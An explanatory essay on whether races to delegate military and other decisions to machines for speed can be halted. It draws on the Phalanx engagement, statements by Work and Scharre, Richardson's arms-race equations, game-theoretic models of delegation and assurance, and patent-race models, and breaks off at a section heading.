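# Can a race to automate decisions for speed be halted once one side is faster?

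## What a race for decision speed is and what halting one would mean

A speed race is a contest in which each side keeps cutting its decision or reaction time because being faster than its rival gives it an advantage. Armies, trading firms and defenders of computer networks all compete this way. When the machinery is already fast, the slowest part of the response is often a person, and the easiest way to save time is to let a machine decide instead. A rival that sees this has a reason to do the same. Some officials and scholars think nobody has a choice once this process begins, while others think it depends on conditions that people can change.

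On 30 January 2024 an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement came within about a mile of the USS Gravely, an American destroyer in the Red Sea, before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. The gun can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute, as Lendon reported in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, put the speed of Houthi cruise missiles at around 1,100 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a missile covers the last mile in about five seconds. In that time a sailor would have to notice the missile, recognise it, decide to fire and aim. According to the U.S. Navy, Phalanx can do all of this by itself, from searching for a target to checking whether the target has been destroyed. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, write that militaries consider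 such automatic settings necessary because missiles and mortar shells can leave people no time to react.

### Speed, delegation and the decision loop

Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it. A side has a tempo advantage when it can observe, decide and act before its rival can respond. The advantage depends on the gap between the two sides' latencies, so a headquarters that needs ten minutes has the advantage over a rival that needs an hour but not over one that needs ten seconds. A reaction time that was once good enough no longer is when the rival gets faster.

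Delegation means letting a machine make a decision that a person used to make, with or without a person able to stop it. Under supervised automation, the machine acts on its own and a person can interrupt it. Military writers call this person "on the loop" and a person whose approval the machine needs "in the loop". The power to interrupt is worth less when there is less time to use it, and someone supervising a Phalanx may have only seconds to object. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026) that lawmakers need to ask how autonomous a weapon is, rather than whether it is autonomous.

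A side can also gain speed without letting a machine make any of its choices. It can act faster, with a quicker missile or a gun that fires more rounds. It can also get its information faster. A destroyer like the Gravely has several weapons that reach farther than the gun, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), and a crew that identifies a missile farther away has more time to choose among them. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, had information in mind when he said in 2015 that machines would "help humans make better decisions faster", as quoted in Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation* (2015). Here a person still decides, but sooner and with better data.

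Faster sensors and weapons add to the pressure to delegate decisions to machines. In a hypothetical case, sensors need 30 seconds to find and identify a target, an officer needs 20 seconds to decide, and the weapon needs 10 seconds to launch. If engineers cut the sensor and launch times to a tenth, the total falls from 60 seconds to 24, and the officer accounts for 20 of them. Any large gain after that has to come from the officer's 20 seconds.

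The US Air Force pilot and strategist John Boyd described fighting as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. Orienting means using training and experience to make sense of what one has seen. The action changes the situation, so the fighter has to observe again and the loop repeats. A pilot who completes the loop faster than the opponent keeps changing the situation before the opponent has finished reacting to the last change. Strategists call this getting inside the opponent's loop. It works only if the faster pilot also orients well, because a pilot who misreads the situation makes mistakes sooner.

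### What "halted" could mean

Someone who asks whether a speed race can be halted may have any of these outcomes in mind:

- Both sides stop. Neither cuts its latency further, and perhaps both hand some decisions back to people.
- Both sides accept a speed limit. They go on competing, but neither responds faster than an agreed minimum delay, or neither lets a machine take certain decisions.
- The follower gives up. It concludes that it cannot catch the leader and spends its money elsewhere, while the leader keeps its machines.
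- Speed stops being decisive. A market can collect orders for a moment and execute them together at one price, so that arriving first earns nothing. A country whose nuclear missiles can survive an attack can afford to wait before it answers one.
- The race moves to another quantity. Once both sides react about as fast as physics allows, they may compete on numbers, concealment or the quality of their predictions.

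Ending the race would therefore not necessarily put people back in charge. If the follower gives up, the leader's machines may keep making decisions as before.

A head start also gives the two sides different reasons to refuse a deal. Freezing both sides at their present speeds would leave the follower permanently behind, while a common limit would take away an advantage the leader has already invested in. The leader will therefore tend to prefer the freeze and the follower the common limit, and they may fail to agree even if both want the race to end. A stock exchange can avoid this problem because traders must follow its rules, which it can change so that speed matters less, but states have no such authority above them.

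### The argument that nobody can halt it

The case for thinking that delegation is inevitable has four premises:

1. Speed decides the contest.
2. People are the bottleneck.
3. The rival will delegate.
4. Nobody can enforce a limit.

If all of them hold, a side that keeps people in its decisions will lose, so even a reluctant side will delegate to machines.

Altmann and Sauer report a public conversation on 30 March 2016 between Work and the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius. Work said that the United States would not give machines "lethal authority", the power to decide for themselves to kill, except for "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. He then conceded that the country might meet a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would have to decide how to compete. The scope of Work's exception is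 not fixed, because how much of a war goes faster than human reaction time depends partly on the rival's machines. A rival that speeds up therefore expands the area in which Work's own rule permits delegation.

Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, interpret Work as saying that the final handover of lethal authority to machines is inevitable. Two news reports of the conversation make him sound less certain. In AFP's *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016), the words "It is going to happen" refer to unmanned vehicles in general, including a converted F-16 that would fly beside a crewed jet. Breaking Defense's *DepSecDef On Boosted Humans & Robot Weapons* (2016) reports that Work "danced around a bit" when Ignatius asked how the United States would counter an enemy that gave robots lethal authority.

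*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) quotes a question Work asked in May 2016: if competitors "go to Terminators" and these turn out to be "able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad, how would we respond?" Work was supposing that enough speed can make up for poor judgement. The argument needs this stronger claim, not just the claim that speed helps, because otherwise a slower side with better judgement could still compete.

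The premise about speed is most convincing for single engagements. Altmann and Sauer expect that "operational speed will reign supreme" among unmanned systems, because a drone that decides for itself avoids the radio delay between an operator's command and the aircraft's response, which gives it an edge over a remotely controlled drone. The premise is less convincing for whole wars. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed again in the war on Iran, even with help from AI. This is evidence that a side can have the faster machines and still not achieve its war aims, though one failed campaign does not show that fast engagements are worthless.

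Whether people are the bottleneck also depends on the decision. Altmann and Sauer estimate that communication takes up to a few seconds and human deliberation a few minutes. People can keep general oversight if a force can wait that long without losing; otherwise, software has to react. In an interview that the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gives a reason to keep people in the slower decisions. A commander can tell a person to use force in self-defence but not to start a war, and the person will interpret that sensibly. Scharre doubts that a machine would, and thinks that more autonomy would have made the Cuban Missile Crisis more dangerous.

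Breaking Defense (2016) reported that Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, feared other countries would acquire comparable autonomy and be "much more ruthless about how they employ it than we are". People in Washington often say this of China. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he does not hear it from the serving and former Chinese officers he talks to, who are sceptical of AI and want control from the top. Such conversations are weak evidence of what a government would do if it were losing a war. Even a state that only expects its rival to delegate decisions to machines faces the same pressure as one that has seen it happen.

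Enforcement looks hard because, as Altmann and Sauer point out, an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one can look identical from outside. The difference may be a checkbox on a screen. No state would let foreigners inspect its weapons software, and a state that did could change the software back minutes after the inspectors left. Political agreement has also been lacking. China, Israel, Russia and the United States all declined to sign a joint declaration on responsible military AI at a 2026 summit in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

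Even so, Altmann and Sauer think the race could be stopped. They want a treaty banning weapons that make life-and-death decisions, and they propose that every relevant weapon carry a tamper-resistant recorder of the data passing between it and its operators. An international body could demand the recordings after a suspicious incident. The recordings could expose cheating, but too late to help a side that had already lost a battle because of it. The scheme therefore deters cheating only if the consequences of exposure would outweigh the benefits of victory.

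The four premises also leave out the drawbacks of delegation for the side that delegates. Altmann and Sauer mention the danger that machines will fire on their own forces faster than anyone can step in, which gives militaries a reason to keep people involved. The argument holds only if militaries fear being slower more than they fear this danger.

### Arms race or adoption competition

Newspapers and officials often call this an "AI arms race". Scharre argued in 2021 that the phrase was wrong, using a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace. Wallace's definition requires two or more rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of their rivalry. That means growth above 10 percent a year, and sometimes 20 to 25 percent, against a historical norm of 4 to 5 percent. Bloomberg Government estimated the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal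 year 2020, or roughly 0.7 percent of a budget of over $700 billion. Doubling that amount in a single year would have raised the whole budget by less than 1 percent.

Spending is a poor measure of a race for speed, though, because the only difference between a supervised weapon and an unsupervised one may be a ticked box on a screen, which costs almost nothing. Scharre saw the danger as an "arms race in speed", using the term in the looser sense that biologists do. Predator and prey can both evolve to run faster over many generations while neither gains on the other. Armed forces that automate to keep up with each other could likewise end up with no relative advantage and less control over what their weapons do. Political leaders might even find their own troops acting faster than the leaders can make decisions, too fast for anyone to call off.

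Scharre still holds both parts of that view. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that military AI is "clearly not an arms race", estimated that it makes up about 1 percent of the US defence budget, and called the rivalry between the United States and China an "adoption competition". If American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months while the US military is five to ten years behind the frontier, the laboratories' lead hardly matters compared with which military learns to use the technology. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists eight bottlenecks that slow this learning in the US military.

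Scharre thinks slow institutions do little to slow the race. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he predicts that drone swarms will overwhelm human defenders, that adversaries will respond with more autonomy of their own, and that people will no longer be able to supervise everything the machines do. He wants the United States to adopt AI faster and keep it under human control, but these aims conflict wherever control takes time. He likes the idea of a speed limit on war, but told 80,000 Hours that he does not know how anyone would impose one in practice.

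### Some terms from game theory

Scharre describes the rivalry as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, helps to classify such situations. In a two-player version, each rival must either delegate decisions to machines or hold back.

A dominant strategy is a side's best choice whatever the other side does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own.

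In a prisoner's dilemma, each rival does better by delegating, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to delegate. Both would be better off if both held back.

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to delegate if the other delegates. Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both delegate.

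The policy that Work described in March 2016, to withhold lethal authority from machines unless a competitor forces a change, fits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma, which is what people who call the race inevitable usually have in mind. If both rivals really have those preferences, each will hold back as long as it is confident that the other is doing so. Once one delegates lethal authority to machines, the other does best to follow, and then neither gains by reversing the decision alone. They would have to reverse it together, each trusting that the other had really done so.

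## Arms race models and the choice to hand decisions to machines

The best-known mathematical model of an arms race has no choices in it. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began work on it while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes that its two equations have structured how most later analysts think about arms races. They follow the armaments of two countries, x and y, over time:

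x′ = ay − mx + g

y′ = bx − ny + h

Here x′ and y′ are the rates at which the two stocks grow or shrink. The numbers a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called m and n "fatigue", because the burden of a country's existing arms slows its further arming. The terms g and h are grievances, which make a country arm even against a rival that has no arms.

### When Richardson's race settles down

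The first country stops building when x′ is zero, at x = (ay + g)/m. One extra unit on the other side therefore adds a/m units to x eventually. The second country answers each of those with b/n units of its own, so a full round of reactions turns one unit into ab/(mn) units. Successive rounds shrink and the arming settles if mn exceeds ab, but they grow if ab exceeds mn.

Disturbances grow or fade at rates r that solve (r + m)(r + n) = ab. The two solutions are real, add up to −(m + n) and multiply to mn − ab. Since their sum is negative, both are negative exactly when their product is positive. Every disturbance therefore fades exactly when mn exceeds ab.

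Suppose that a = b = 0.5, that m = n = g = h = 1, and that the first country starts with 6 units against the other's 1. The race settles because ab, at 0.25, is less than mn, at 1. If a and b rise to 1.5, ab becomes 2.25, which is greater than mn, and armament grows without limit.

| Time | x and y when a = b = 0.5 | x and y when a = b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 and 1.0 | 6.0 and 1.0 |
| 1 | 3.5 and 2.4 | 7.3 and 6.9 |
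| 2 | 2.7 and 2.4 | 13.0 and 12.9 |
| 5 | 2.1 and 2.1 | 65.0 and 65.0 |

The head start disappears with both the weaker and the stronger reactions. With the weaker reactions, both countries settle at 2 from any starting point, so a one-off cut in weapons has no lasting effect in this model. With the stronger reactions, two countries that disarmed completely would rearm because of their grievances. Stopping such a race requires changing the coefficients, by making the rivals less reactive or their arms more burdensome.

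Smith points out that Richardson never fixed what x and y stand for, so one could read them as speed of reaction. But the model fits a speed race poorly. The follower in the example starts with a sixth of the leader's arms and catches up without interference, whereas in a speed race it might lose everything while still behind. The model also assumes smooth growth, but delegating decisions to machines is closer to an all-or-nothing change. Most importantly, nobody in the model compares options. Richardson said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

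The evidence for the equations is also thin. Richardson tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as the equations predict for an unstable race. But spending can also grow exponentially for reasons inside each country, such as pressure from arms manufacturers, even if neither side reacts to the other. Smith reports that most surveys have found little sign of stable equations of this type. Military spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

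### A game of delegation

A small game can put the choice back in. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a model from the literature. Two equal rivals each decide whether to keep people in their decisions or to delegate to machines. If both keep people, each scores 0. Four quantities determine the rest:

- s1 is the value of speed against a human-paced rival.
- s2 is the value of speed against a machine-paced rival, meaning the loss a side avoids by not being the slow one.
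- c is the cost a side expects from its own machine's errors.
- k is the extra danger to each side when two automated systems interact, for instance when each reacts to the other's mistakes before anyone can step in.

Compared with staying human-paced, a side that delegates gains s1 − c if its rival is human-paced and s2 − c − k if its rival is machine-paced. In the table, s2 is always 4 and c is always 2.

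| s1 | k | Gain against a human-paced rival | Gain against a machine-paced rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Both delegate |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Nobody goes first, but everyone follows |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | −1 | One side delegates, the other stays slow |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | Nobody delegates |

When s1 is 5 and k is 1, delegating is each side's best choice no matter what the other does. Both sides delegate, neither is faster than the other, and each ends with −3 from machine errors and the extra danger. Each would have had 0 if both had held back, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

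When s1 falls to 1, a side that delegates first loses 1, and two rivals who trust each other both hold back. This is the assurance game that fits Work's stated policy. If one side delegates by mistake, the other follows and both end with −3.

With s1 at 5 and k at 3, the first side to delegate gains. The other side loses 4 if it stays slow and 5 if it delegates too, so it rationally stays slow, and the race stops with one side faster. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each side wants to be the only one that delegates, so both may rush to do it first, and if they delegate at the same time, both end with −5.

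With s1 at 1 and k at 3, neither has a reason to delegate, even if the other does so by mistake.

A follower is effectively forced to delegate when s2 is greater than c + k, regardless of s1, the value of going first. Showing that a rival will delegate is therefore not enough to show that one must do the same. In the table, the follower delegates as long as k is below 2. A military that believes two automated forces would set each other off has reason to stay slow, provided it can bear the resulting loss.

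### How much it costs to be the slow one

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) asked what allows states to cooperate when no authority can enforce their agreements. He thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of danger, and this restraint gives the rival less to fear.

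Jervis's example is Europe after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could safely wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. American officials similarly disagreed about a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

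In the delegation game, s2 is the loss from being exploited. If s1 is 5, k is 1 and c is 2, delegation is dominant when s2 is 4. If better shelters and spare forces reduce s2 to 2.5, a side whose rival has delegated would be 0.5 worse off if it followed, so it can choose not to delegate.

Jervis also considered whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defence does, a state can restore its security by adding less than its rival added, so each reaction is smaller than the last, as in Richardson's stable case. If attack does, states must respond quickly and strongly, and Jervis thought this was why Richardson's theory suited the years before 1914. European leaders then believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation and win. Trench warfare showed that they were wrong, but the belief had already pushed them to hurry. Rivals who believe that speed decides wars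 will therefore act on that belief even if it is false.

They may also overlook the option of holding back. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared the cases where only Britain built, only Russia built, or both built, but omitted the case where neither did. It concluded in favour of building.

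Jervis adds that a prisoner's dilemma is less hopeless when the rivals expect to play it repeatedly. Suppose each side in the delegation game holds back until the other delegates, then delegates in every later round. Cheating yields 3 once and −3 in every round after that, so a side gains nothing overall by cheating if it gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one. The threat of retaliation works only if the victim survives the first round, so it is weakest where a single fast attack could decide the conflict.

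### Fear of the other side's fear

In the models so far, each rival knows what the other wants. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could fall victim to their expectations of each other. The version in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, reissued as Schelling (1980), begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

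Schelling first gave each side a known probability, P, of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack h, suffering one −h, and a simultaneous attack 0. Both hold back as long as each side's P is below 1 − h. With h at 0.5 and a 20 percent chance on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. At 80 percent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Schelling had been looking for a gradual spiral, but in this model fear does not change either side's decision until P passes the limit, when war becomes certain.

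The spiral appeared when Schelling added imperfect warning systems. A side that wants to miss fewer real attacks has to act on less evidence, which means more false alarms. If it thinks an attack has become more likely, it makes its system more sensitive, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. The rival then has a reason to do the same. Schelling called such a system the "rational, mechanical counterpart" of a frightened person's nervousness.

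The two systems stabilize if the product of their responses is below 1, the same kind of condition as Richardson's. Suppose each side adds half a percentage point of danger for every point the other adds. An initial rise of one point on one side then leads to a total rise of 1.33 points on that side and 0.67 on the other. If each side adds more than a full point in response, the danger keeps growing.

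Rivals could agree to make their systems less sensitive, but Schelling saw that neither could check whether the other had done so. Each side's sensitivity depends on its rule about how much evidence to wait for, and a rival can't see that rule any more than it can see a weapon's software settings. Schelling therefore looked for changes that a rival can observe. Suppose h is 0.5, and one side has a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake while the other has a 60 percent chance. The steadier side prefers to strike first, the other knows it, and both end with 0. If the steadier side could not achieve surprise, it would get 0.08 by waiting and 0 by attacking. It would therefore wait, and the other side would get 0.56.

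A faster side can thus benefit from visibly giving up some of its ability to attack by surprise, or from paying for the slower side's warning system. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. This can calm a race without the slower side catching up, but only if the faster side values peace more than a successful surprise attack.

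### How restraint unravels and how talk can restore it

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) model a gradual spiral that arises without warning systems because each side is unsure of the other's motives. A country that stays unarmed loses d if its rival arms. Arming costs c and brings a benefit μ if the rival stays unarmed. This is the delegation game with s1 = μ, s2 = d and k = 0, except that each country knows only its own c. A country whose c is below μ is a committed racer, which arms whatever its rival does.

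Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that d is 2 and that μ is 0.01. Only 1 percent of countries are then committed racers. But a country that allows for a 1 percent chance of facing one will arm if its own cost is below about 0.03, so 3 percent of countries arm. A country that allows for a 3 percent chance that its rival will arm will also arm if its cost is below 0.07, so the share rises to 7 percent, and then to 15, 31 and 62 percent. In the next round everyone arms, even though 99 percent of countries would have held back if they had been sure their rival would too.

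Baliga and Sjöström proved that this happens, however small μ is, whenever F(c)d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of countries whose cost is c or less. The condition fails if countries with low costs are rare enough, because each round then adds too few new racers to alarm the rest. It also fails if the two sides know each other's costs almost exactly. Both can hold back even if only one country's cost is publicly known, provided that cost is well above μ and committed racers are rare.

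The danger of two automated systems interacting, k, also slows the unravelling because it reduces what a side gains by following. In the numerical example, a k of 1.1 would stop the process once about 9 percent were prepared to delegate.

Could the two sides simply talk first? Every country wants its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so one would expect all of them to give the same reassurances and nobody to believe them. Baliga and Sjöström showed that talk can work anyway, though in an odd way. Each country announces "Dove" or "Hawk" before it chooses:

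- Countries with high costs, the great majority, say Dove and mean it.
- Countries with the lowest costs, including the committed racers, also say Dove, so that their rival stays unarmed while they arm.
- Countries with fairly low costs say Hawk. They care most about matching what the rival does, and this message settles the matter.

If both say Hawk, neither arms, since each has learned that the other is not a committed racer. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both arm. If both say Dove, only the insincere ones arm. Fear had spread from the committed racers to everyone else through the hawks, and the hawks' announcement stops this by removing them from the group that says Dove.

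With the numbers above, both countries hold back about 68 percent of the time, compared with never when they cannot talk. In about 12 percent of cases, an insincere dove arms against a sincere one. If only one country in a thousand is a committed racer, both hold back about 88 percent of the time. Talk can produce this much restraint but does not guarantee it, because the same model has another equilibrium in which talk works only about half the time, and one in which both sides ignore the messages.

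There are historical examples of both sincere and insincere doves. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963. Hitler was insincere when he agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's.

Their remedy has two limits that matter for a speed race. First, the messages are sent before either side arms, and once one side has visibly armed, the other's best reply is to arm too. Second, such messages do nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side already knows the other will arm regardless. Baliga and Sjöström note that a large first-strike advantage makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

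### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give an economic argument for reading the AI race this way. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly human abilities in every area. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly, while checking the machine's work remains expensive because it takes human time. It becomes "privately rational" for firms to deploy systems that nobody has checked, since they keep the gains and society bears much of the risk. They call slowing automation "a futile goal given the incentives across firms and nations".

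In the delegation game, their argument suggests that c is low for whoever makes the decision, because the errors harm others. This makes delegation more likely to be worthwhile, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires that the rivals end up worse off than if both had refrained. Two firms that both profit from unchecked AI while the public is harmed are not in a prisoner's dilemma with each other. They would have no reason to agree on a halt, and only an outsider could make them stop.

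Catalini and colleagues do want an outsider to act, and they propose liability rules that make firms pay for the harm their systems cause, which amounts to raising c. Delegation is dominant when s1 = 5, s2 = 4, c = 2 and k = 1. If liability raises c to 3.5, going first still gains 1.5 but following loses 0.5. If c rises above 5, nobody delegates. Slowing automation can therefore work where one government can charge both rivals.

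The race is harder to halt across borders, because a government that acts alone raises c only for the firms it can reach. Catalini and colleagues expect a country with strict liability to gain a competitive advantage, since customers would trust its AI systems. If customers will not pay for that trust, the country's firms may stay slow while foreign rivals delegate decisions to machines.

Whether AI laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on what each would do if it were certain that the others had stopped. Reassurance from rivals will not stop a laboratory that would keep racing anyway. If most would stop, they are in an assurance game, and talks or inspections could help. The fact that they are racing now does not show which game they are in, because laboratories that distrust one another would race in either.

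## Models of races with a leader and a follower

The delegation game starts with two equal rivals who each choose once. In most real races, one side is already ahead, and both can watch each other and reconsider. Economists studied such contests in models of patent races, in which firms pursue the same invention and the first to make it takes the reward. In these models, whether a lead ends the race depends mainly on whether the follower can still overtake the leader.

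### How a small head start can end a race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms with the same technology. Each pays a running cost for as long as it does research. Its chance of making the discovery in the next instant rises with its experience, which is the time it has already spent on research. The first firm to make the discovery gets the whole prize, and a firm that stops cannot start again.

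The result depends on the assumption that one firm alone would expect a profit, but two firms that both kept going until one succeeded would each expect a loss, because together they would pay for two research programmes and win only one prize.

As an invented example, suppose the prize is worth 100, research costs each firm 10 a year, and a firm's success rate rises by 0.02 with each year of experience. If we ignore interest, a lone firm takes 8.9 years on average to succeed and expects a profit of about 11. If two firms start level and never quit, one of them succeeds after 6.3 years on average. Each has a 50% chance of winning the prize, so each expects to lose about 13.

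Now give one firm a head start of a year. Both would still expect a loss if neither ever quit, but their prospects improve as they gain experience. After about 1.3 years of work, the leader would break even against a rival that never quits. The follower would break even only after 1.7 years of its own work, when the leader has done 2.7. The rest follows by reasoning backwards:

1. Once the leader has passed its break-even point, it stays whatever the follower does. The follower still expects a loss, so it quits.
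2. Just before that point, the leader knows that the follower is about to quit and leave it alone in a profitable race. It therefore stays, and the follower gains nothing by waiting.
3. The same reasoning applies a moment earlier, and so on back to the day the follower could have entered. It never enters.

The size of the head start makes no difference. A leader one day ahead would break even about a day and a half before the follower, and the follower would still give up. Fudenberg and colleagues call this epsilon-preemption, epsilon being the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. The follower quits because it can never become the favourite, even though it may be giving up a good chance of winning (about 44 percent if it is a year behind and almost 50 percent if it is a day behind).

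This argument assumes that neither firm can commit itself in advance. If the follower could irrevocably commit to continuing, the leader would quit instead. A government that has made its own withdrawal very difficult is therefore harder to discourage than one that can change its mind.

### Leapfrogging after a breakthrough

Leapfrogging means passing the leader and becoming the favourite to win. It can happen when research has several stages and luck decides who completes each one. Fudenberg and colleagues modelled two stages, making a preliminary invention and then developing something patentable.

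Take a prize V of 100, a second-stage success rate θ of 0.1 a year, a second-stage running cost c2 of 6 a year and an interest rate r of 5 percent. If both firms reach the second stage, each one's position is worth

W = (θV − c2)/(r + 2θ) = (10 − 6)/(0.05 + 0.2) = 16

The numerator is a firm's expected winnings per year minus its costs. The denominator is the interest rate plus the chance per year that either firm finishes the race. For a firm alone in the second stage, the denominator has only one θ, so its position is worth 26.7.

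Suppose the follower is still in the first stage, with a success rate of 0.2 a year. Reaching the second stage is worth 16, so its chance of getting there is worth 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 a year. It stays in the race only if its running cost is below 3.2 a year.

| First-stage running cost | Before the preliminary invention | After one firm has made it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Both race | The follower stays |
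| 4 | Both race | The follower quits |
| 6 | Nobody starts | No race |

At a cost of 4, two firms that never quit would each expect to lose about 0.8. In the one-stage race, an expected loss like this made the follower drop out at once. Here both firms race anyway, because whichever makes the preliminary invention first will have the second stage to itself, and this makes the race worth about 3 to each firm at the start. One firm still drops out, but only after the other has made the preliminary invention.

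In this example, experience does not improve a firm's chances, so a head start within the first stage is worthless. When experience does help, Fudenberg and colleagues found that the follower may quit at once, race for a limited time or race throughout, depending on the values assumed. An early breakthrough by the follower can make the former leader quit, but after a certain date the former leader has enough experience to keep racing anyway.

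### Leapfrogging out of sight

A follower can also get ahead because the leader sees the follower's progress too late. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, the firms must cover a fixed number of steps. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two at more than twice the cost, and it learns its rival's choice only after the period ends.

Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 10 and two steps cost 30. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two steps away. If the leader were certain to take one step, the follower would take two, draw level and have an even chance of the prize. If the leader were certain to take two, the follower would quit, and the leader would have wasted money on the second step. Each therefore has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the leader takes two steps 40 percent of the time, the follower also takes two steps 40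 percent of the time, and the follower wins in 12 percent of cases.

A follower two or more steps behind cannot catch up in one period, so it quits. If the firms see each other's moves twice as often, half that lead is enough to make the follower quit. As the delay in seeing each other's moves shrinks towards zero, any lead is enough, so epsilon-preemption returns.

Better information thus ends this race sooner, in the leader's favour. It can also make rivals rush. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models firms that keep improving an invention and must decide when to patent it. When each can see the other's progress, both file earlier, with less developed inventions, because they fear the other will file first. Secrecy reduces this fear. Similarly, a military force might put an automated system into service before it is ready because it can see that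 a rival's system is nearly complete. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models races that can bring disaster on both sides, where delay matters for a different reason.

### How hard each side tries

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) model two players who take turns moving towards a finishing line, with no luck involved. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on how far each player has left to go, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it turns spending into progress.

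Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, derived a formula for one version of this race. If progress rises with the square root of spending and both players are equally patient, a player that values the prize four times as much as its rival does can start twice as far from the finish and still make the rival give up. A country with slower machines but more at stake might discourage a faster rival in the same way.

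Vickers also describes a race in which a challenger wants the prize and a defender only wants to deny it to the challenger. If the defender is close enough to the finish to beat any attempt, the challenger does not move, so the defender has no reason to move either. This holds even if the challenger is somewhat closer, more efficient and more eager.

In this model, unlike in the other patent races, both sides stop. A state that wanted only to keep a rival from gaining a tempo advantage could also stop, provided it noticed every advance in time and kept the ability to overtake. A state that also wanted the advantage for itself would have a reason to continue after the challenger had stopped.

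When luck plays a part, a lead slows the race but doesn't end it. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage race. In a worked example in Vickers's thesis, a player chooses its rate of progress. The figures below are for a prize worth 1, and the chances of winning follow from the rates.

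| Stages left for leader and follower | Leader's rate | Follower's rate | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% |

When one player leads by two stages, the players' combined rate is less than a fifth of its level when they are tied. The follower never quits, because it can reduce its effort and spending to almost nothing, whereas in the 1983 model it had to pay the full running cost or leave. A lead is therefore more likely to end a race that requires large continuing spending than one a follower can pursue cheaply. *Racing with uncertainty*, a laboratory test with human players, found only limited support for the 1987 theory.

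### Why followers gamble

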